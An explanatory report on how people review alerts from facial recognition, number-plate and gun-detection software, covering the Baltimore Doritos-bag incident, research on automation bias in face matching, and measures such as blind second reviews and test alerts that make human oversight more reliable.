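The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) calls for human checks on facial recognition because overseas developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population and nobody could rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people. The commissioner still found that the New Zealand trial complied with privacy law and that its benefits justified its use. The company's evaluators had estimated that serious harm, such as assaults, fell by 16 per cent.

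Foodstuffs North Island has kept the system but raised the match setting from 90 to 93 per cent, according to its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Two trained employees must still agree that the faces are "reasonably identical", and if they don't, staff take no action. The company trains them to check the security footage as well as the alert.

The same rules make these decisions hard to audit. The system deletes the alert's face image at midnight and sends head office a record without the picture. This protects the privacy of shoppers, including those the system flagged by mistake. But unless the shop still has its ordinary security footage, an auditor can tell only that two employees agreed, not whether they were right.

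### What footage can and cannot settle

Clear footage can usually show whether an object is a gun and whether a camera read a plate correctly. A second person can look at the same footage and disagree with the first reviewer.

Footage is much weaker evidence of a stranger's identity, because even a close resemblance does not rule out a relative or an unrelated lookalike. The recording may still help by showing something that can be checked against other records, such as a card payment or the readable plate of a car the person gets into.

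Intention is even harder to judge from footage. The Florida student told police that he was "unaware" he was holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. His principal's letter to families, which WKMG printed, asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of "pretending to have a weapon". Both were describing the same few seconds of video, in which a reviewer could see how he held the clarinet but not whether he was pretending it was a gun.

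### Recording the decision

Reviewers need a third option besides confirming or rejecting an alert, because some footage doesn't show whether the alert is correct. Without that option, a reviewer with an unreadable picture has to guess, and the next person to handle the alert won't know it was a guess.

Esparza's blurry photograph was a clear case of "cannot tell", but he never said so on the radio, and Kim took his silence to mean that he had confirmed the plate. If Esparza had said "photo unreadable, plate not checked", Kim would have known that the plate still had to be checked. When the footage is inconclusive, someone can sometimes check another way. Kim could have read the plate at the red light, and a school can send someone to look.

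A useful record includes the reviewer's name, the recording and the minutes watched, and lists the features that matched and those that did not. "Match confirmed" is not enough, because a careless reviewer can write it as easily as a careful one. Reviewers should also send their reasons with the alert, so that an officer at the scene knows whether the reviewer saw a trigger and a barrel or only a dark shape.

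### When a rejection does not arrive

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers rejected a false gun alert within two minutes, and police still pointed guns at a 16-year-old. The alert came from Omnilert, software that searches the school system's cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times for the evening of 20 October:

| Time | Event |
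|---|---|
| 7.04 | Omnilert sends an alert from Kenwood High School |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Taki Allen was sitting outside after football practice. He had eaten Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket, The Baltimore Banner reported. Police ordered him to the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed him and searched him. He later said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

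According to a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

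The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Under the district's procedure, only the central safety office was supposed to confirm an alert and call the police. Other staff received alerts "for awareness", but anyone who receives a picture of a possible gun can call for help. The procedure called for waiting until an alert was confirmed, but the principal acted on this one without confirmation.

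Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required the police, so waiting would usually have been right. A principal who has heard nothing more about an alert should assume it is probably false and ask the safety office before calling anyone else.

People also made the alert sound more certain as they passed it on. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, and the officers went to look for a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that after officers searched Allen, several of them looked at the alert picture together and decided that the object looked more like a bag. If they had studied the picture on the way, they might have approached him differently.

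People still disagree about what caused the software's error. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. The reviewers could see that there was no gun without knowing which explanation was right.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, separately questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't show that, but comparing the written reasons for many such decisions across schools and students might.

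The inspector general advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, to have everyone view them in the Omnilert app instead of by text, and to train staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* cites a warning in the same report that the school system loses control of the alert once the police are involved. A cancellation must therefore reach the police dispatcher and the officers on the road as well as school staff. It would be harder to miss if it appeared across the alert picture, where a person zooming in on a phone is already looking.

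## Why do reviewers tend to agree with the machine?

Reviewers mostly agree with a machine because it is mostly right, and agreeing for that reason is not a fault. Automation bias begins when they accept its output with less checking than the decision needs. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert, as Sergeant Kim did when he stopped Denise Green over a misread number plate. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a school guard who relies on gun detection software may stop watching the screens and miss a real gun that the software failed to detect. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no alert to examine later.

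Researchers have proposed several causes. People may look less carefully once they have an answer. They may come to trust a machine that has often been right. A number such as "96%" may act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. When several people handle the same alert, it may also become unclear who is responsible for it, as it did among the officers in Green's case.

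The opposite failure is alarm fatigue, in which people ignore alerts or hurry through them after seeing many false ones. For example, staff in Baltimore County's schools could easily have dismissed a real gun alert after thousands that rarely required the police.

Both failures can come from judging an alert by the system's record instead of by the footage. Even without a machine, people tend to miss what they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people checked whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. An officer in Croydon, where one alert in 161 was false, had even less reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

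Better software could make people worse at catching its remaining errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

### How well people match strangers' faces

Matching strangers' faces is much harder than recognising a friend. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person gets 20 to 30 per cent of unfamiliar pairs wrong, even with good pictures in a laboratory. Comparing two faces may seem easy because most people can recognise a friend in a poor photograph.

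Candidate lists are harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists like those Australian passport staff check for fraud. Software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. People had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

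| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent. They would never have caught a fraud, so the score alone does not make them a better reviewer, but it does show how little daily practice had improved the passport staff's accuracy. The staff had been in their jobs for between two months and 26 years, and those who had served longer did no better. The specialists chose a wrong face less often than the others but missed the right one about as often. There were only seven specialists, and the researchers could not tell whether training or natural ability explained their scores.

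The software makes the reviewer's task harder because it searches a huge collection for the closest lookalikes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used current commercial software to find pairs of different people whom it would wrongly match at three levels of strictness. They showed a selection of these pairs to 801 untrained volunteers, who did not see the software's answers, so the experiment measured skill at comparing faces and not automation bias. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings.

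Raising the threshold removes most false alerts, but it also means more missed suspects, and the false alerts that remain are the hardest for a person to recognise as false. The effect on reviewers may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs at each level. It also varied between the four products they tested, so two systems with the same error rate may produce errors that are not equally hard for reviewers to spot.

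### The effect of a "same person" label

A reviewer who can't tell whether two faces belong to the same person has little reason to overrule the software. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much the software's answer influences people's own. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 test pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so any difference between the two halves' answers had to come from the label.

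| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The "same person" label raised false matches from 19 to 25 per cent, but most of the false matches would have happened without it, because people are poor at the task. Volunteers who saw the "different people" label missed more of the true matches, which is close to an error of omission.

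The experiment also tested whether labels work by reducing attention to the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested. If so, people should have become worse at telling true matches from false ones, but Howard and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before people answered "same", and a "same person" label lowered that standard. Attention may still matter in a control room, where an operator might watch alerts for hours. These volunteers took about 15 minutes and could look at the faces for as long as they liked.

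Labels swayed volunteers as much when they were attributed to a person as when they were attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. So if a second reviewer knows that a colleague has confirmed the match, the colleague's answer may lower their standard just as the software's would.

### Scores, rankings and criminal records

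Many face search systems show facts about each candidate's past as well as a score and a rank. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how scores and personal histories affected 149 people recruited online. Each person compared a picture of a robber with three candidates from a supposed face search. The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online and presumed innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

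In one task, the researchers randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. People rated from 1 to 7 how much each face resembled the robber's, then said which candidate, if any, was the robber.

| Score beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People thought the same face looked more like the robber's when it had a high score, but the score did not measurably change whom they accused. Of the 110 people who accused someone, 38 chose the candidate with a score of 98, 35 the one with 90 and 37 the one with 84. The more worrying result, which is unrelated to the scores, is that 74 per cent of the participants accused an innocent man.

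The other task replaced the scores with personal histories, which were also assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who accused someone, 51 per cent chose the man with the convictions. His average similarity rating was 3.53, only slightly higher than the prisoner's 3.22 and the Coast Guard veteran's 3.14.

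The experiment can't establish that showing a criminal record is more dangerous than showing a score. The faces in the score task were all white and those in the history task were all Black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and they may rely more on other information when a comparison is hard. Many participants also read carelessly. About a quarter of those who accused someone chose the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. Some of them may have noticed the word "prison" but not the dates.

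Still, the result is directly relevant to British retrospective searches, because an investigator who can open the candidates' records may find that some have convictions for similar crimes. A relevant record may be a reason to investigate someone further, but it doesn't make their face any more similar to the one in the search image.

An earlier fingerprint study also found that scores had a weak effect on decisions. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), 23 working fingerprint examiners checked computer-generated lists of 10 or 20 candidates as part of what they believed was their normal casework. The researchers had planted the lists, placing the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or leaving it out. In other lists, they altered the scores.

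Altering the scores did not affect how examiners judged the true match, but its position in the list did, especially when they spent less time on the comparison. When examiners wrongly declared a match, the print they picked was more likely to be near the top, sometimes with the true match further down the same list. In ordinary work, examiners can reasonably expect the best candidate at the top, because the computer puts it there. But if an examiner lets the rank influence the comparison and then reports the result as a separate check on the computer, an investigator may count the computer's ranking twice as evidence.

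Genuine scores can even help reviewers. Mueller and colleagues showed one group of volunteers the software's real similarity scores and another group only its answers, "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were about equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the answers leaned more towards "match". Those who saw scores changed their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold, where software is most likely to be wrong. The answer alone doesn't show how close the score was. Together, these experiments give more reason to worry that reviewers will be swayed by a confident verdict or a place at the top of a list than that they will anchor on a number.

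### When the software is wrong

The most direct test of a reviewer is whether they notice the software's mistakes. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, people answered "same" or "different". They then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The system was right on 72 pairs and wrong on six, and the researchers had told people in advance that it was 92.3 per cent accurate.

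| Pairs | Correct before seeing the system's answer | Correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 65.3% | 78.9% |
| The 72 on which the system was right | about 67% | about 83% |
| The 6 on which the system was wrong | about 44% | about 26% |

The figures in the last two rows are estimates based on the counts of changed answers that Hua and colleagues published. On average, the system made people much more accurate, but on the pairs it got wrong, they did worse than they had done alone. They caught only about a quarter of its errors.

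In the same counts, people whose first answer differed from the system's switched to its answer about half the time when the system was right and about 40 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore almost as willing to give up a correct answer as a mistaken one. People switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 per cent of trials when they had called their first answer a guess, compared with 7 per cent when they had felt definite.

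Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they had less time, but the results did not settle this. On the pairs the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting level after two-second views, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

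The experiment probably understates how well a careful reviewer would do. The volunteers could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, so the experiment shows how easily people abandon a remembered judgement, not how well they check one. The researchers also chose the six errors from pairs that real software found relatively hard to judge. But unlike a detective with an unsolved robbery, the volunteers had no reason to want a match.

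### Overruling software that is right

People also reject good advice. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the software was right on all 160 pairs, and volunteers knew that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. None of the 110 volunteers got a perfect score, though they could have done so by copying the software's answers. Hua and colleagues' volunteers scored 78.9 per cent with help from a system that scored 92.3 per cent alone. Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, although some people may just feel sure of their own answer.

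Rejecting a machine's correct output can do great harm. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

If people using the software do worse than the software alone, it may seem better to remove them. As a rough calculation, suppose a live system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 30 are wrong, about the rate in Western Australia. Reviewers who performed like Hua and colleagues' volunteers would reject about eight of the wrong alerts and about 160 of the right ones. The share of wrong alerts would fall only from 3 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, and the police would miss about a sixth of the people the system had correctly flagged.

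The calculation is a reason to be wary of quick reviews of two faces, but it doesn't justify removing human reviewers. An average accuracy score treats missing a suspect and arresting an innocent person as equally bad, and few people would agree. Reviewers can also use information that the software ignores, such as a pregnancy, a limp or a readable license plate on a nearby car. Some software errors are also obvious to a human. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even very accurate software sometimes matches faces that appear to belong to people of different sexes or races.

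People's judgements of faces also contain information that the software lacks. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, earlier studies got better results by mathematically combining human and machine judgements than from either alone. In those studies, people judged the faces without first seeing the machine's answer. Much of the loss may therefore come from reviewers seeing the machine's answer first, which an agency can change.

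### Experts, cadets and police officers

Most of these experiments used volunteers who had nothing at stake, and professionals may resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who used AI to analyse data and make decisions. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on their own kind of work. Three of the nine had also done this, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. Many of those six used people who earn small sums for online tasks and have good reason to finish quickly.

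This is the best evidence that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, but it comes from a few studies that differed in many other ways. It also depends on what counts as an expert. A doctor reading scans has years of relevant training. The passport staff in White and colleagues' test were also doing the kind of work they do in their jobs, but they were no better than students at comparing faces. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint examiners were trained and believed the cases were real, but the order of the list still affected them.

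Kahn and colleagues found a more hopeful result. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

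In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the public.

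The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is hard to accept as a measure of distrust. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so nearly everyone who received it must have kept their first answer, and many of those answers were probably already correct.

The cadets' training in using AI may explain their advantage, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. They also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52. The model adjusted for practice scores, age and sex, but not for every other way people who choose a military academy might differ from the public. The task was also easier to check than a face match, because a cadet could compare a wing with a printed guide. No such guide exists for deciding whether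 two photographs show the same stranger.

The lab results apply better to an investigator looking at a candidate list on a screen than to an officer on the street with a live alert, who, unlike the volunteers, can talk to the person and ask for identification. For the investigator, the results may even understate the problem. Stewart and Kukucka used three candidates who did not look very much like the robber, while a real search may return 50 or more close lookalikes for a blurred picture. Real users may not be much better prepared than the volunteers, either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

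The exact percentages should not be applied to police work. To find out how many false matches its reviewers catch, a police force would have to test them during ordinary shifts without telling them which cases were tests, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprint examiners.

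## What makes human review more reliable?

A reviewer can catch a false alert only if they have something to check it against, enough skill and time to do so, and the authority to reject it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations often take these conditions for granted. They assume that a machine's suggestion does not influence the reviewer, that the reviewer feels free to disagree, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Some also justify running a faulty system by saying that the reviewer will catch its mistakes.

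There are several ways to make human review more reliable, but most of the evidence for them comes from medicine, fingerprint work and online experiments. Very little comes from studies of police officers checking real alerts.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

If a candidate list is in random order and shows no scores, the reviewer can't tell which face the software ranked highest and has to compare them all. The evidence for shuffling is stronger than for hiding scores. In Dror and Wertheim's study, a candidate's place on the list influenced fingerprint examiners, but altered scores had little effect.

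Scores may still affect how hard people look. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they were too sure of their own judgement. Hiding a score may therefore make a reviewer look harder, but it also removes useful information, such as whether a match only just reached the threshold. An agency can avoid most of this loss by showing the score after the reviewer has recorded an answer.

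Shuffling makes review slower. A reviewer who works down a ranked list of 50 faces can often stop early, because the right face, if it is there, is usually near the top. With a shuffled list they have to look at all 50, which takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds a face. Shuffling can't help with a live alert that has only one candidate.

### Withholding details about the person

A man's criminal record doesn't show whether his face matches a picture, but about half of the people who accused someone in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment chose the man with convictions for similar crimes. A colleague who takes no part in the comparison can prevent this bias by giving the reviewer the pictures without the men's files.

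Giving reviewers the case file can make their review more reliable, because the file may contain a fact that shows the alert is wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while background information about the case did. In a face search, a prison record may show that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime, which rules him out however alike the faces are.

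The reviewer should therefore see the file, but only after comparing the faces and writing down the result. Some details should be available from the start, such as the date of an old custody photograph, which helps the reviewer judge whether ageing could explain a difference.

### An unaided first judgement

When a decision isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the machine's. The machine's answer then can't influence their first one, although it can still lead them to change it.

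In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, volunteers disputed more of the system's errors in their first answers than in their revised ones, but they also initially disputed about a third of its correct results. If reviewers performed like this on 1,000 alerts, 30 of them false, they would initially dispute about 13 of the false alerts and about 320 of the correct ones. Rejecting every disputed alert would lose a third of the people the police were looking for. The agency should instead check disputed alerts further, and it would need staff for more than 300 checks.

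Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer is also difficult in practice, because a reviewer who receives only alerts knows that the software has matched every pair, even if the screen doesn't say so. The agency would have to mix in pairs that the software had not matched. An investigation unit could do this with old footage, but an officer standing beside a camera van could not.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

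Many agencies ask two people to check an alert. The EDPS describes doing this in sequence, where the second person reviews the first person's decision, or in parallel, where each decides without knowing what the other thinks. A parallel check is usually better at catching shared mistakes, since Howard and colleagues found that a label attributed to another person swayed volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer.

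Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept 20 per cent of false alerts. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent of false alerts. If the second reviewer copies the first, both will accept 20 per cent.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some false alerts are harder than others. For example, a quarter of false alerts might show a close lookalike, whom each reviewer accepts 65 per cent of the time, while each accepts only 5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer would still accept 20 per cent of false alerts overall, but both would make most of their mistakes on the lookalikes.

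| How the reviewers' mistakes are related | False alerts that both accept, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40 |
| Both struggle with the same lookalikes | about 108 |
| The second reviewer copies the first | 200 |

Reviewers can also pick up the same habits from the same software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers sorted images of tissue samples with help from a system that was always wrong about one type of image. They made mistakes on that type but hardly any on the others, and they kept making them after the system's help ended. Two colleagues who have used the same face search system for a year may therefore share some of its errors.

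An investigator who hears that the software and two reviewers all agree could easily count three pieces of evidence, when all three have looked at the same resemblance. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated their own reading of a scan and the AI's as if they were independent, although both came from the same patient. The same caution applies to the EU's rule that two people must separately verify some biometric matches.

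Requiring a second reviewer to agree doubles the labour and increases the number of missed suspects. If each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of correct alerts, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 81 per cent of them. If the two disagree and a supervisor just picks a side, one person is again making the decision. It would be safer to record "cannot tell" and look for evidence other than the faces.

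### Time and authority to disagree

A reviewer who receives 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds to check each one, with no breaks and no time to write anything down. If a proper check takes five minutes, 600 alerts will take 50 hours, and the agency will need seven reviewers. Alternatively, it could raise the alert threshold or stop sending alerts that nobody intends to act on.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's typical weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases. Selective checking may be sensible for marking, but it would be hard to defend to someone arrested on an alert that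 nobody had time to check. Checking a sample has the same weakness. The EDPS points out that it finds mistakes only after they may have done harm, so it is better suited to audits.

The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) does not count mistakes caused by an impossible workload as automation bias. The distinction matters because training a reviewer to be more sceptical doesn't give them more time. The paper also distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Sergeant Kim, who didn't read the rest of Denise Green's number plate, fits the first description. The supermarket staff who saw Te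 Ani Solomon's identification and still thought she was someone else seem closer to the second.

An instruction to read the whole plate might have been enough for Kim. For people who have seen the contrary evidence, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction to the software, such as prompts that make users reflect on their decision or draw attention to reasons the machine may be wrong. Friction slows every decision, including the easy ones, and reviewers may learn to click through the prompts.

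Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally overrule it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A police reviewer whose supervisor counts arrests may face similar pressure. An agency can reduce this pressure by judging reviewers on whether their decisions were right, and never on how many alerts they approve.

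### Choosing and training reviewers

White and colleagues' test of passport staff showed that years of service are a poor guide to how well someone compares faces. An agency should therefore test applicants on pairs of faces whose identities it already knows, and retest them later. This leaves fewer reviewers and makes waits longer. Even the specialist examiners in that test got about three in ten candidate lists wrong, so an agency still needs independent evidence when a skilled examiner confirms a match.

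Warnings about AI errors help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from a biased AI system. In one experiment, some of the 175 students read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The statement about errors did more to stop people following bad advice, even though both statements gave the same accuracy. In a later experiment, people who had read a general warning and used the system still made more mistakes than people who worked without it.

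A large experiment with teachers suggests that the direction of the machine's error matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were right, so they could easily work out that the mark was wrong. Some saw work that deserved 8, making the suggested mark too harsh, while others saw work that deserved 2, making it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

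| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed it came from AI. The estimated difference was 22 per cent after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 14 per cent in the raw averages. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no reliable difference. Teachers' answers to later questions suggest that they took harshness as a sign of competence, but this explanation is less certain than the main result.

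A false match is more like a harsh mark than a lenient one, because it counts against the person. If reviewers of alerts behave like these teachers, they will be most reluctant to correct a machine when it wrongly flags someone. This is a weak inference, because the teachers marked only one exercise each and compared no faces, and Howard and colleagues found no such difference between human and computer labels in face matching. It is still worrying that, whichever label they saw, teachers on average left about half of the three-point harsh error in place, even with the right answer in front of them.

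The teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they give an agency no reason to assume that staff with computer skills will be good at overruling AI.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says training must show people "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The EDPS also recommends showing trainees examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which doing so reduced automation bias. For gun detection, trainees could spend an hour looking at pictures of clarinets, umbrellas and crisp packets that the software had flagged as guns.

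Explanations from the software are a less promising remedy. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions and can increase misplaced trust. But putting more effort into checking made people less complacent. A reviewer may therefore gain more from having to write down one difference between two faces than from seeing a coloured map of the features the software compared.

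Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They recommend rotating staff and teaching them to recognise fatigue. Their paper is about AI agents that carry out long tasks, but face reviewers might also benefit from regularly comparing faces without the software's help.

### Mixing test alerts into the queue

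*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. To keep reviewers attentive when real errors are rare, the EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a method used in airport screening. The X-ray machine sometimes adds an image of a gun to the scan of a bag, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught it.

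False alerts are the rare event for an alert reviewer, so most of the test alerts should be false. These should be difficult, such as pairs of strangers whom the software has wrongly matched, because rejecting a pair of obviously different faces shows only that the reviewer is paying attention. Some test alerts should also be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

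A test alert can do harm if it sends an officer to look for a person who doesn't exist, so someone must withdraw each test as soon as the reviewer has answered. Frequent tests may also make reviewers so suspicious that they reject more correct alerts.

The results show how often reviewers accept false alerts, but only if there are enough tests. A reviewer who misses 1 per cent of false alerts has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99 to the power of 300). A reviewer who catches all 300 therefore probably has a miss rate below 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Thirty tests without a miss show only that the rate is below about 10 per cent, at the same confidence. As a rule of thumb, when there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of tests.

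| False test alerts | Missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

A reviewer who gets five false test alerts per shift needs 60 shifts to reach 300. An agency can reach that number sooner by combining a whole team's results, but a good team average may then hide one careless reviewer.

Reviewers can reasonably aim for a perfect score when reading number plates, but they probably cannot achieve one when comparing strangers' faces, a task at which even specialists make many mistakes. The tests are still useful for faces, because an agency that learns its reviewers accept 20 per cent of false matches will know not to rely heavily on their approval.

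### Why a low rejection rate proves little

Agencies often know how many alerts their reviewers reject, but this number alone does not measure quality, because very different situations can produce the same low figure. In this example, neither reviewer rejects any correct alerts.

| Out of 1,000 alerts | False alerts | False alerts rejected | False alerts accepted | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
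| Good system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Poor system, careless reviewer | 200 | 10 | 190 | 1% |

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were using their own judgement. The figure can't show whether they were, because officers who judged every case correctly would also agree 95 per cent of the time with a program that was right 95 per cent of the time.

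Test alerts can help separate the system's errors from the reviewers' errors. Suppose reviewers reject 80 per cent of false test alerts and 10 per cent of correct ones, and they reject 12 per cent of live alerts. If they review live alerts equally well, about 3 per cent of live alerts must be false. The system would then be more accurate than the 12 per cent rejection rate suggests, and about four in five rejections of live alerts would be mistakes.

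### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI system could check every alert within seconds and would never get tired. It would be most useful if it examined something the first system had not. In Denise Green's case, another plate reader might have made the same mistake with the blurry plate, but a program that recognised makes of car could have identified a Lexus when the records showed a GMC truck.

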